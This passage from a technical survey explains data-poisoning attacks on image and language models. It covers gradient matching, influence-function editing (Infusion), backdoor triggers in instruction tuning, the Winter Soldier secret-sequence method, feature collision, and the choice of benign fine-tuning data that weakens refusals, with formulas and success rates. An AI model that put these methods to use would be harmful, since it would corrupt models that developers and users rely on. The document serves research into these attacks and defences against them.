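Looking ahead requires training steps on clean data as well as poison, for every proxy and every change to the poison. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, put the cost of MetaPoison at nearly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. Their alternative starts from what an unrestricted attacker would do, which is to put the target photograph into the training data with the wrong label. Training on it would push the parameters in some direction g_adv. A clean-label attacker can't include that photograph, but can alter other pictures so that training on them pushes the parameters the same way. Let gᵢ be the training gradient of poisoned picture i. The attacker minimises

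1 − (g_adv · Σgᵢ) / (‖g_adv‖ ‖Σgᵢ‖),

which is 0 when the two directions coincide and 2 when they are opposite.

Only the sum of the poisoned pictures' gradients has to point in the same direction as g_adv. If g_adv is (1, 0), the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) each point well away from it, but their sum, (2, 0), points the same way. A defender who examines poisoned pictures one at a time may therefore find little that connects them to the target.

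Matching works because a training step that moves the victim's parameters by −αg changes the attacker's loss by about −α(g_adv · g). The attacker's loss therefore falls whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, even though the victim is only trying to reduce the training loss. Geiping and colleagues proved that if this alignment persists and the steps are small enough, the attacker's loss keeps falling until its gradient vanishes. Lasting alignment is a strong assumption, since the attacker matches gradients at the parameters of one trained proxy and the victim passes through many others. In an experiment that tracked alignment throughout training, they found that on average it stayed positive for the poisoned network, while for a clean one it turned negative after an early phase.

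The method needs one trained proxy and computes gradients only for the poisoned pictures and the target. With 1% poison on CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 90% of attempts against an 18-layer network, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. It also worked on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, with an 80% success rate when 0.05% of the images were poisoned. Making that poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor, whereas Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 days.

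These figures depend on how well the attacker anticipates the victim's training. Many developers randomly shift, crop and flip pictures during training, which cut the success rate of poison made without such changes from 100% to 32.5%. Building the same changes into the attack raised it to 91%. On a stricter public benchmark, poison made with the 18-layer network succeeded 45% of the time against networks of the same design but only 8% against an older design called VGG11. Using proxies of several designs raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

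The averages also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient matching against 100 photographs of aeroplanes, trying to make networks misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes. Average success was 79%. More than half of the 900 attacks worked every time, but 17% worked less than 40% of the time. Photographs that networks trained on clean data recognised steadily throughout training were generally harder to attack. Attacks succeeded 94% of the time on the aeroplanes that these networks recognised least reliably and 47% on those they recognised most reliably. The gap can widen when there is less poison. For photographs of dogs, it was negligible at 1% poison, but at 0.1% success was 66% on the easy targets and 26% on the hard ones.

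### From pixels to words

Gradients are harder to use on text than on images, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a small amount. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to use them on text anyway. The attacker picks an ordinary phrase, such as a film title, and tries to make a review classifier label every review containing it as positive. The poisoned examples must not contain any part of the phrase, so that a victim who notices the problem can't find them by searching for it.

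They looked one training step ahead. Differentiating L_adv after that step gives

∇_S L_adv = −η Mᵀ ∇_θ L_adv,

which is the earlier formula with the inverse Hessian replaced by the learning rate. The calculation still contains second derivatives, in M, but ignores how strongly the other data holds each parameter in place. As in MetaPoison, the attacker averages over several proxies from different stages of training.

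The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the embeddings of the tokens in a poisoned example. If the token at one position has embedding e, replacing it with a token whose embedding is e′ changes the attacker's loss by approximately (e′ − e) · ∇ₑL_adv. In the invented embeddings from earlier, "nurse" is at (0.8, 0.2), "doctor" at (0.9, 0.1) and "gravel" at (0.1, 0.9). If the gradient at the position of "nurse" is (1, −2), changing the word to "doctor" would raise the loss by about 0.3, while changing it to "gravel" would lower it by about 2.1. Multiplying the table of embeddings by the gradient scores the whole vocabulary at once.

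The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one word for another is a large one. Wallace and colleagues therefore used the scores to shortlist replacements, computed the actual loss after one training step for each, and kept the best. They started from sentences that contained the trigger phrase and repeated this process until they had replaced every token in the phrase. The resulting sentences often read as broken English.

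With 50 such examples among about 67,000, a classifier labelled 49% of negative test sentences containing the film title as positive. Its accuracy on other text fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Another attack was meant to make a small language model, fine-tuned on some 50,000 online comments, write negatively about a certain product. With 150 poisoned examples, nearly 20% of the model's texts about the product were negative. In machine translation, up to 150 poisoned examples, some of them repeated, produced the intended mistranslation in over 40% of test sentences, although here the examples could share one word with the trigger.

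Against the classifier, however, 50 plain examples that contained the phrase succeeded 100% of the time. The optimisation therefore made the poison harder to find by searching but did not make it stronger. An attacker who doesn't mind the phrase appearing in the data would do better without the optimisation.

*Winter Soldier* (2025) combines gradient matching with a different treatment of words to make a language model learn a secret sequence that never appears in its pretraining data. At each position, the attacker optimises probabilities over the vocabulary and feeds the model the corresponding weighted average of embeddings. Probabilities vary smoothly, so ordinary gradient steps work. The attacker then draws tokens from these probabilities, and the resulting text may match the gradient less well than the averages did.

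### Differentiating through the whole run

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) returned to the full training run in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. They compute what they call a metagradient, the exact derivative of a finished model's performance with respect to some feature of its training, such as the training data. Like Muñoz-González and colleagues, they work backwards from the last step, but they recover earlier states by rerunning parts of training instead of reversing updates. Their algorithm saves the state of training at a few points and recomputes any state in between by training forward from the last saved point before it, with the same data in the same order. Repeating this on shorter and shorter segments keeps memory and time manageable. For a run of 1,024 steps, with segments halved each time, the algorithm stores about 20 states at once and does the work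 of about 11 training runs.

Even an exact gradient can be useless. With standard training procedures, Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite values, or gradients that changed too abruptly to be useful for optimisation. Certain modifications made the outcome of training respond more smoothly to changes in the data. For example, they averaged neighbouring values inside the network instead of taking the maximum, and scaled down its final output.

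They then tried to lower a network's accuracy on all new images, which is harder than changing its answer for one, because the poison has to undo what the network learns about every class from the clean data. The attacker could change the pixels and labels of 1,000 of the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%). Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%. The best previous method, which first picks a bad model and then looks for poison that would produce it, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same limits. Its developers had reported a larger drop, but with pixel values outside the range of a real image.

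The 14-point drop in accuracy is almost six times the percentage of the data that the attacker controlled. Earlier attacks on deep networks had struggled to reduce accuracy by more points than the percentage of data they controlled. Part of the effect depends on the smoothed training procedure, which a real attacker could not impose on the victim. When Engstrom and colleagues gave the same poison to a network with standard training, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, still a far larger drop than earlier attacks had achieved. The rewritten images did not have to look natural or keep their correct labels, so this is not evidence that inconspicuous poison could do as much damage.

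A better approximation of the inverse Hessian also helps. Liao and colleagues treat each layer separately and represent its part of the Hessian by two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that reduces a trillion entries to two million. With 3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, an existing attack on a small network lowered accuracy by 3.4 points with this method instead of 2.0, and the poison took 6.2 hours to make instead of 21.5. But a simpler method that avoids bilevel optimisation was faster and more effective at a related task, altering pictures so that nobody can train a useful model on them.

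### Why small image models suit these attacks

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so an attacker who can alter 1,000 pictures has about three million values to adjust. One gradient gives a direction for adjusting all of them at once, whereas testing each value separately would take about three million training runs. Because pixel values are nearly continuous, the attacker can take a small step in the gradient's direction and still have a valid picture, which may look no different to a person.

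Training is also short. Engstrom and colleagues' victim trained for only 12 epochs, so they could train a new network after every change to the poison and check whether the attack was improving. Because the networks are small, keeping two dozen proxies, or proxies of several designs, takes little compute. Much of the poison's success on unfamiliar victims depends on these proxies.

The experiments also favour the attacker. The proxy usually trains on nearly the same clean pictures as the victim, and often has the same design. The poison typically makes up 1% or more of the data, and the victim trains on it again in every epoch, up to 200 times in Huang and colleagues' tests. The poison was a far smaller share of the data in the 250-document pretraining experiment.

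## Why gradient-based optimisation becomes impractical for large models

Gradient attacks face four obstacles on large language models. The amount of computation grows with the number of parameters, training runs are long, text cannot be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can, and the attacker knows little about the victim model. A method that overcomes one of these obstacles can still fail because of another.

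### Memory for the Hessian and for gradients

The exact bilevel gradient requires the inverse of the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is (8 × 10⁹)² = 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take up 128 million terabytes at two bytes each.

The gradient for one training example has one number per parameter, so it takes 16 gigabytes. Alpaca, a public instruction dataset that many researchers use for fine-tuning, has about 52,000 examples, and storing a gradient for each would take about 830 terabytes. An attacker with a single target behaviour can avoid this storage by computing the gradients one at a time, comparing each with the direction that would help the attack, and discarding it. But an attacker who wants to reuse the gradients for other targets, or compare examples with each other, has to store them or recompute them.

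The figures are smaller if the victim uses LoRA, because only the added weights change during training. The table assumes two bytes per number and compares the network of 450,000 parameters that Muñoz-González and colleagues barely managed to affect, a LoRA run with 40 million added weights, and full training of a model with 8 billion parameters.

| | 450,000 weights | 40 million weights | 8 billion weights |
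|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the Hessian | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Memory for the Hessian | 0.4 TB | 3,200 TB | 128 million TB |
| Memory for one gradient | 0.9 MB | 80 MB | 16 GB |
| Memory for 52,000 gradients | 47 GB | 4.2 TB | 830 TB |

With LoRA, the gradients for the whole of Alpaca fit on a large disk, but the Hessian is still far too big to store.

### Looking back through training

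An attacker can avoid the Hessian by differentiating through the training steps, but then needs the state of the model at each step. Recording every arithmetic operation would take terabytes even for a toy network that recognises handwritten digits, according to Engstrom and colleagues. Saving only the state after each step takes much less storage. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the state includes the parameters and two running averages for each. At four bytes per number, this is 96 gigabytes per step for a model with 8 billion parameters, or about 98 terabytes for 1,024 steps.

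Engstrom and colleagues' method saves a few states and recomputes the rest, which needs far less memory. Halving the segments each time requires about 20 stored states, or 1.9 terabytes, and the work of 11 training runs. Splitting each segment into 32 parts requires about 64 stored states, or 6 terabytes, but reduces the work to three training runs. Memory therefore doesn't rule out exact gradients through a short fine-tuning run. But in pretraining, one gradient through a million steps would take the work of 21 pretraining runs with halving, and the attacker needs a new gradient after every change to the poison.

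Each step also takes more computing time than in ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that computing the second derivatives takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary gradient computation. Their program also needs more precise, slower arithmetic, and the specialised software that speeds up normal training doesn't yet support these calculations.

They nevertheless computed exact gradients for Gemma 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, during LoRA fine-tuning to pick the most useful examples from a pool of 270,679. For each example, they used the gradient to estimate whether adding another copy to the training data would help or hurt. Training on the selected examples gave accuracy 1.3 points higher on one benchmark and 1.5 points higher on another than training on the whole pool. An attacker could in principle use the same calculation to choose among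 existing poisoned examples.

Even a gradient that is practical to compute may be useless, as Engstrom and colleagues found with standard image training. To test for this, they train a model on the original data, again on slightly shifted data, and a third time on data shifted twice as far in the same direction. They then measure how consistently the two shifts move the parameters in the same direction. If the victim's training procedure scores poorly on this test, the attacker cannot change it.

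### Text has no small changes

The poisoned texts in *Winter Soldier*, the experiment that taught language models a secret sequence, were 256 tokens long, with a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens. That allows 49,136²⁵⁶ ≈ 10¹²⁰¹ different texts. An attacker can't avoid searching through these texts by following a gradient in small steps, as with images, because a small step from one token's embedding usually leads to a vector that doesn't belong to any token.

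In the invented embeddings from earlier, "nurse" is at (0.8, 0.2) and "gravel" is at (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the optimisation moves the vector for "nurse" to (0.5, 0.5), where the attack would work well. The attacker has to publish a word, and the closest one is still "nurse" (0.42 away, compared with 0.57 for "gravel"), so rounding to the nearest word undoes the whole improvement.

*Winter Soldier* optimises probabilities over the vocabulary, which postpones the choice of actual words. Each position in the text has 49,136 adjustable numbers, so a text of 256 tokens has 12.6 million. During optimisation, the model might receive an equal mixture of the embeddings for "nurse" and "gravel". The gradient is accurate for that mixture, but the published text will contain one word or the other, and neither will necessarily affect training as the mixture did.

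The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, causes another difficulty. The optimisation produces a sequence of tokens, but the attacker can publish only text. If the sequence contains "sun" followed by "flower", the victim's tokenizer may convert the text into the single token "sunflower". *Winter Soldier* reports that such mismatches are common. It therefore ran its secret prompts through the tokenizer again before the optimisation, so that the victim's tokenizer would produce the same tokens.

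### What the attacker does not know

The attacker doesn't know the victim's clean data, the order of that data, the learning rate or, in pretraining, the random starting weights. Huang and colleagues dealt with this uncertainty in image models by averaging over 24 proxy networks, but doing the same with language models takes a lot of computation. Training the largest model in *Winter Soldier*, which has 1.4 billion parameters, took 128 GPU-hours on a high-end chip. Training 24 such proxies would take over 3,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 2,000 for the whole project.

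Fine-tuning is easier to anticipate because the victim often starts from published weights. But the attacker doesn't know which clean examples the victim will use, or whether preference training or reinforcement learning will follow. A derivative computed only to the end of fine-tuning does not account for later changes to the model.

### Influence functions

Influence functions avoid repeated training by estimating the effect of a change to the training data from a single trained model. Statisticians were using them by 1982, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. Their usual purpose is to identify which training examples caused a certain behaviour, but an attacker can use the same estimates to choose which examples to add or alter.

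Let ℓ(z) be the loss on a training example z, and add it to the total training loss with a small extra weight ε. The trained parameters then move at the rate

dθ\*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇_θ ℓ(z),

and the attacker's loss changes at the rate

I(z) = −(∇_θ L_adv)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_θ ℓ(z).

Setting ε to 1 adds a copy of the example, and setting it to −1 removes it. Suppose the model is the mean of 100 points, with 99 at 0 and one at 10, so θ\* = 0.1. The gradient for the point at 10 is 0.1 − 10 = −9.9 and the Hessian is 100, so θ\* changes with ε at a rate of 0.099. Removing the point should therefore lower the mean from 0.1 to 0.001. The true mean without it is 0, so the estimate is very close and requires no retraining.

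The formula still contains the inverse Hessian, but the attacker can calculate v = H⁻¹ ∇_θ L_adv once and use it for every example. Each score, −vᵀ ∇_θ ℓ(z), then takes one gradient and one dot product. Differentiating the score with respect to the example gives the bilevel formula again, which shows how to edit the example. The difficulty is calculating v without constructing the full Hessian.

### EK-FAC and TRAK

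*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used an approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). Like Liao and colleagues' method, EK-FAC treats each layer separately and represents the layer's curvature with two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together.

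Combining the main directions of the two matrices gives a set of directions in which the layer's weights can move. EK-FAC measures the curvature along each of these directions, which corrects some of the error from using two small matrices. To apply the inverse, it divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction plus a small constant, called damping. Without damping, dividing by a curvature of 0.0001 would multiply a component by 10,000, and a few nearly flat directions would dominate the result. With damping of 0.01, the factor is about 99.

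TRAK (2023) instead shortens the gradients, multiplying each one by a random matrix to get a much smaller vector. Random projections approximately preserve the angles between vectors, so two gradients that pointed in similar directions still do. If each short vector has 4,096 numbers, the vectors for 52,000 examples take about 430 megabytes instead of 830 terabytes. Muhamed and colleagues tested a version that also uses the short vectors of clean training examples to approximate the curvature with a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The attacker still has to compute every full gradient once, so TRAK reduces storage much more than computation.

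The computation needed for gradients still limits what researchers can study. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 ways of scoring training examples, but this limit restricted them to LoRA fine-tuning on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Scores based on gradients and scores based on embedding similarity ranked the examples in almost unrelated orders. They did not retrain models to see which ranking was right, but an attacker can't assume that an easily computed similarity score will pick the same examples as an influence function.

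### What the estimates miss

Like the bilevel formula, influence functions assume that training has reached an exact minimum, and also that the change to the data is tiny. Neither assumption holds when someone fine-tunes a language model for a few passes and an attacker alters dozens of examples. Approximating the curvature adds further error.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested influence estimates on four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They scored the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, picked 2.5% of them from either end of the ranking, and retrained each model with those examples either deleted or given double weight. Influence functions are meant to predict the effects of such changes, but the effects were weak and unstable and sometimes went in the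 wrong direction. Varying the weight did not make them more consistent.

Then they kept the same questions and rewrote the answers, either as abstentions or as attempts to answer. This changed the models' behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and much more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. Rewriting worked for examples from both ends of the ranking. The scores therefore seem to identify examples that matter for a behaviour, but give little indication of whether those examples strengthen or weaken it. An attacker could still use the scores to decide which examples to poison. However, the rewritten answers openly demonstrated the behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that poison would work if it hid its purpose.

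Influence scores also ignore how examples work together. Muhamed and colleagues write the success of a poison set S as

R(S) = c + Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ + …,

where aᵢ is the separate effect of example i and bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having both i and j in the set. Adding up influence scores leaves out every b. Suppose examples A, B and C raise attack success by 10, 9 and 6 points when used alone. A and B teach nearly the same thing, so together they give 11 points, while A and C complement each other and give 18. An attacker who ranks by individual scores picks A and B.

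More accurate influence estimates would improve the a terms but could not supply the missing b terms. Muhamed and colleagues call the error in the a terms precision loss and the omission of the b terms additivity loss. In their experiments, a higher TRAK score did not reliably mean a more successful attack.

### *Infusion*: editing documents by influence

Rosser and colleagues built a complete attack using influence functions. The attacker makes small edits to documents already in the training data rather than adding examples of the target behaviour, so the poison doesn't have to resemble the behaviour it causes. The method scores the training documents with EK-FAC, picks the 100 that look most useful to alter, and follows the gradient of the score to edit them. The victim then repeats the last part of its training on the edited data.

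The 100 edited pictures made up 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Rosser and colleagues took 200 test pictures and tried to make a small network assign each one to each of the ten classes, which gave 2,000 experiments. The probability of the target class rose in all of them, by 23 percentage points on average. The share of experiments in which the network predicted the target rose from 10% to 37%. It started at 10% because one of the ten targets for each picture was the class the network already predicted. In the other 1,800 experiments, the attack changed the prediction 547 times, or 30%.

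The result depends heavily on timing. The victim model trained on the edited pictures only during the last of ten epochs, starting from the same network that the attacker had used for the calculations. When Rosser and colleagues let it train on them for longer, the effect generally shrank, even though the model saw the poison more often. This is probably because influence functions describe small changes around one trained model, and longer training moves the parameters too far for that. By contrast, Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching had succeeded against networks trained from scratch. Poison made with one network design also had only a weak effect on another. Planting 100 copies of the test picture with the wrong label usually worked better than *Infusion*.

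The attack had little effect on text. Rosser and colleagues trained a 4.8-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to encrypt short strings by shifting every letter a fixed number of places. They then tried to make it use a different shift from the one in the prompt. In their main example, the attack made the wrong shift more probable, but the model remained confident in the right one. The attack worked best where the model already gave the wrong answer some probability.

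They then trained a model of 8 million parameters on 2.12 million children's stories and tried to make it predict one animal where it would normally predict another. They changed about 19 tokens in each of 100 stories. The target animal's probability rose more than those of the animals they had not targeted, but the model's most probable word changed in only about 0.1% of the relevant places. Many of the replacement words in the edited story they print make no sense, so a reader would notice the tampering.

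Rosser and colleagues blame poorer influence estimates and the need to choose whole tokens. The need to choose whole tokens can't be the full explanation. In the encryption experiments, they added the optimised vectors directly to the embeddings, which a real attacker could not do, and the model still preferred the right answer. They conclude that there is no good evidence such attacks would survive a full pretraining run or the training that follows it. Luo and colleagues, who treat *Infusion* as the closest work to their own, stress that it changed behaviour reliably only in image networks.

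### *Winter Soldier*: gradient matching that worked

*Winter Soldier* had already shown in 2025 that gradients could produce effective poison for language models more than a hundred times larger than the one in Rosser and colleagues' story experiment. The method is defensive, and lets the owner of a dataset check whether a company has trained a model on it. The owner plants texts in the dataset that teach the model a secret response to a secret prompt, both of which are random sequences of tokens. To create these texts, the owner matches their gradient to that of the secret prompt and response.

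The tests used models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each victim model trained from scratch on 5 or 10 billion tokens, with starting weights different from the proxy's. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. For the largest model, that is at most 500,000 tokens, or about 2,000 texts of 256 tokens, counting repeats.

The owner tests for the secret by counting how many tokens of the response are among the model's most likely predictions, for instance the top 20. A random token has a 20 in 49,136 chance, or about 0.04%, of being in the top 20. With four secrets of five tokens each, a model that had never seen the poison would have a probability below 10⁻⁵⁵ of matching the 1.4-billion-parameter model's result by luck. Accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

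This is conclusive evidence that the model learned from the poison, but passing this test is easier than carrying out a typical attack. A token counts as learned even if the model ranks it twentieth, whereas an attacker usually needs it to rank first. The secret prompt is also unrelated to normal text, so no clean document teaches the model a different response. Rosser and colleagues tried to change predictions that millions of stories had reinforced, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

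Poison made with a proxy of one size also worked on victims of another, and larger proxies worked better. In a test with four one-token secrets and a victim of 135 million parameters, the reported probabilities imply that one secret reached the victim's top ten predictions when the proxy was the same size, two with a 360-million-parameter proxy, and three with the largest proxy. Four secrets are too few to measure the advantage precisely. All the proxies shared the victim's tokenizer and general design, and *Winter Soldier* does not establish whether the poison would work with a different tokenizer.

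The texts are incoherent, and a public classifier for web text rated them all as low quality, so a developer who filters pretraining data would probably remove them. Planting the secret openly also taught it to the model more effectively. As with Wallace and colleagues' attack on review classifiers, optimisation made the poison harder to find by searching for the secret, but no more effective.

### Impractical, but not impossible

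Gradient-based poisoning of large language models is impractical, but these results do not show that it is impossible. Gradient matching needs only gradients from a trained proxy, not the Hessian or a record of the training run. Each gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on current hardware. An attacker with enough storage can also compute exact gradients through a short fine-tuning run, and LoRA reduces the resources this requires.

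More computing power would not remove the other obstacles. Of the two successes with language models of a billion parameters or more, *Winter Soldier* produced text that a simple filter catches, and Engstrom and colleagues selected existing examples rather than writing new ones. Neither experiment tested whether optimised poison still works after preference training.

Testing poison sets directly also takes relatively little compute. Muhamed and colleagues needed about 40 minutes on one graphics processor for a full-scale train-and-test run with an 8-billion-parameter model and LoRA. Computing an exact gradient through 1,024 steps takes as much compute as three to 11 training runs, not counting the extra work for second derivatives. With the same compute, an attacker could test several complete poison sets and measure how well each one works. On text, the attacker can use a gradient only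 to find candidate changes, and still has to check them.

### Cheaper signals in 2023 and 2024

Wan, Wallace and colleagues abandoned differentiating through training early. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), they judged the methods of Huang's and Wallace's earlier papers intractable for models of more than 10 billion parameters. To make a model treat any text that mentions a certain name as positive, they chose poisoned examples using only a proxy model's outputs.

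They derived their score from a much simpler model, a classifier that counts words and adds up a weight for each. If s is the total for a text and the name appears n times, training on that text with the label "positive" changes the loss at the rate

∂L/∂w = −n / (1 + eˢ),

where w is the weight of the name. The size of this derivative determines how far one training step raises w. A text that the model already considers positive, with s = 2, contributes 0.12 per mention. A text that it considers negative, with s = −2, contributes 0.88, about seven times as much. The best poisoned examples therefore mention the name often and look negative to the model, but carry a positive label. Wan and colleagues scored texts by adding a normalised count of mentions and subtracting a normalised probability of "positive" from the proxy.

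With 100 wrongly labelled examples, the poisoned model misclassified 92.8% of negative test texts containing the name, across 13 tasks it had not been trained on. The rate fell to 55.6% when every label had to be correct. The attacker could then use only positive texts that looked negative to the model, which in practice meant faint praise.

Selecting examples by score did not always work better than selecting them at random. In a comparison with 100 wrongly labelled examples, random selection did better on sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%), while selection by score did better on toxic-language tasks (70.7% against 37.7%). Wan and colleagues preferred the score because its effect was more even across tasks. Like an influence function, the score rates each example separately, so it doesn't show whether two examples teach the same thing.

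Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, still used gradients, but for a smaller problem. They searched for a trigger that, when added to the end of an input, makes the model more likely to give the target answer without further training. The search shortlists and tests replacement tokens much as Wallace and colleagues' did, but it doesn't differentiate through the training process, so it needs no second derivatives. However, it requires access to the victim model's losses and gradients, which an outsider rarely has.

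The attacker then put the optimised trigger into 40 training examples, about 1% of the data, and left their labels unchanged. On film reviews, a poisoned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters correctly classified only 2.9% of negative reviews that contained the trigger, compared with 96.1% for a clean model on ordinary reviews. With an arbitrary short string as the trigger, the figure was 17.3%. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the arbitrary string was more effective, reducing the figure to 3.1%, compared with 16.1% for the optimised trigger. On two models from Google's Flan-T5 family, the arbitrary string had almost no effect, while the optimised trigger reduced the figure to 8% or less. Part of the optimised trigger's advantage may not come from poisoning, because a trigger selected this way already pushes the model towards the target answer before any poisoned training.

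## Attacks that use embeddings

An attacker who can't compute gradients through the victim's training can still examine how a model represents a text. Running the text through the model once (a forward pass) produces its embedding. The attacker then looks for poison whose embedding is close to that of a useful target, such as a photograph that the victim should misclassify, a set of harmful examples, or the questions that users are likely to ask. Choosing among existing texts takes only forward passes. An attacker who alters a text or picture to move its embedding may also use gradients, but these are computed through a finished model, not through its training.

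Hidden representations take up far less memory than gradients. Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so one hidden representation takes up 8 kilobytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for one gradient.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With the invented embeddings from earlier, "doctor" at (0.9, 0.1) and "nurse" at (0.8, 0.2) have a cosine of 0.99, while "doctor" and "gravel", at (0.1, 0.9), have a cosine of 0.22. Doubling both entries for "gravel" would double its dot product with "doctor" but leave the cosine at 0.22, because the cosine depends only on direction.

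How much a close embedding helps the attacker depends on what the victim does next. A search system that ranks passages by their embeddings uses the same quantity the attacker optimised. But if the victim trains the model further, the embeddings change, so closeness before training may poorly predict how the model behaves afterwards.

### Feature collision in image models

Developers of image classifiers often start with a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of pictures, and train only its last layer on their own pictures. The rest of the network, called the feature extractor, stays fixed and turns each picture into a vector. The last layer separates the classes with a flat boundary between these vectors. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed how to exploit this arrangement with an attack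 called feature collision.

Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label one particular photograph of a fish, t, as a dog. The attacker starts from a picture of a dog, b, and looks for the picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f is the feature extractor. The first term pulls the vector of the new picture towards the vector of the fish. The second keeps the pixels close to those of the original dog, and β sets the balance between the two. A person who checks the result sees a dog and labels it as one. During training, the boundary moves to put this picture on the dog side, and the fish photograph, whose vector is in almost the same place, ends up on that side as well.

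Shafahi and colleagues trained the last layer of a well-known network on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish, plus one poisoned picture. They repeated the experiment 1,099 times with a different target each time, and the attack always worked. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. An earlier attack based on influence functions had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The setting partly explains the perfect success rate, because the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 pictures and could therefore fit them all, including the poison.

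A single poisoned picture no longer worked once the victim trained all the layers. The altered dog has a fish-like vector only because of small flaws in the network's early layers, and training on that picture with the label "dog" corrects them. The dog's vector moves back among those of other dogs, while the fish's vector stays where it was. Shafahi and colleagues raised the success rate to about 60% for one pair of classes by using 50 poisoned pictures, each made from a different original and overlaid with a faint copy of the target. Huang and colleagues found that feature collision never succeeded against networks trained from scratch, whatever the amount of poison. In that setting, the attacker makes the poison before any feature extractor exists.

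### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also tends to fail when the attacker doesn't know which feature extractor the victim uses. Two networks place the same pictures at different positions in feature space, so a collision in one may not be a collision in the other. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) pointed out that closeness does not guarantee success even within one network, and proposed surrounding the target with poisoned examples instead.

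For example, in two dimensions, if the target's vector is (1, 1) and the only poisoned picture is at (1.2, 1.2), a straight boundary can still pass between them and leave the target in its proper class. Two poisoned pictures at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are much further away, but the target lies exactly halfway between them, so any straight boundary that has both of them on the dog side has the target there too. Zhu and colleagues proved that every linear classifier that assigns the poisoned pictures to a class will also assign the target to it if, and only if, the target's vector is a weighted average of theirs, with non-negative weights that add up to one. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than half the time against networks the attacker had no access to.

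Their search stopped moving the poison once the target was just inside the surrounded region, where a small difference between networks could put it outside again. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) gave every poisoned picture the same weight, which places the target near the centre. This made the attack more successful and removed the slowest part of the calculation, so making ten poisoned pictures took seven minutes instead of about ten hours.

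Much of this success depended on how researchers had set up their tests. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first reproduced the original experiments, with success rates of 92% for feature collision and 88% for Zhu and colleagues' attack. When they switched to a more common training algorithm and randomly flipped and cropped the training pictures, the rates fell to 51% and 19%. Some of the supposedly clean-label pictures were also visibly distorted, including one of a cat that had become unrecognisable.

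The benchmark from this work included victims trained from scratch. Aghakhani and colleagues report that gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time on CIFAR-10, while every other attack, including their own, succeeded less than 3% of the time. But on a second image dataset their attack did best, at 44%, although they had not designed it for this setting. Researchers still use feature collision and its successor to test defences, including filters that compare the embeddings of training examples, as in *SAGE* (2026).

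The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) considers feature collision best suited to victims who take a model pretrained on clean data and fine-tune it on a smaller, poisoned dataset. People usually adapt pretrained language models by fine-tuning them, so a similar attack might work on text.

### Picking fine-tuning examples by similarity

Fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless data can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the harmless examples responsible. They ranked existing, unaltered examples by their similarity to a small set of harmful requests with compliant answers, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the 100 highest-ranked ones.

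They compared two ways of measuring similarity. Representation matching takes the model's hidden representation of the last token of each answer and computes the cosine. Gradient matching compares the gradients that the examples would produce in the first training step. Let g(z) be the gradient of example z, scaled to a standard length, g_harm the average gradient of the harmful examples, and g_safe the average gradient of the same requests answered with refusals. The score is

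g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe,

so a high-ranking example pushes the model towards compliance and away from refusal.

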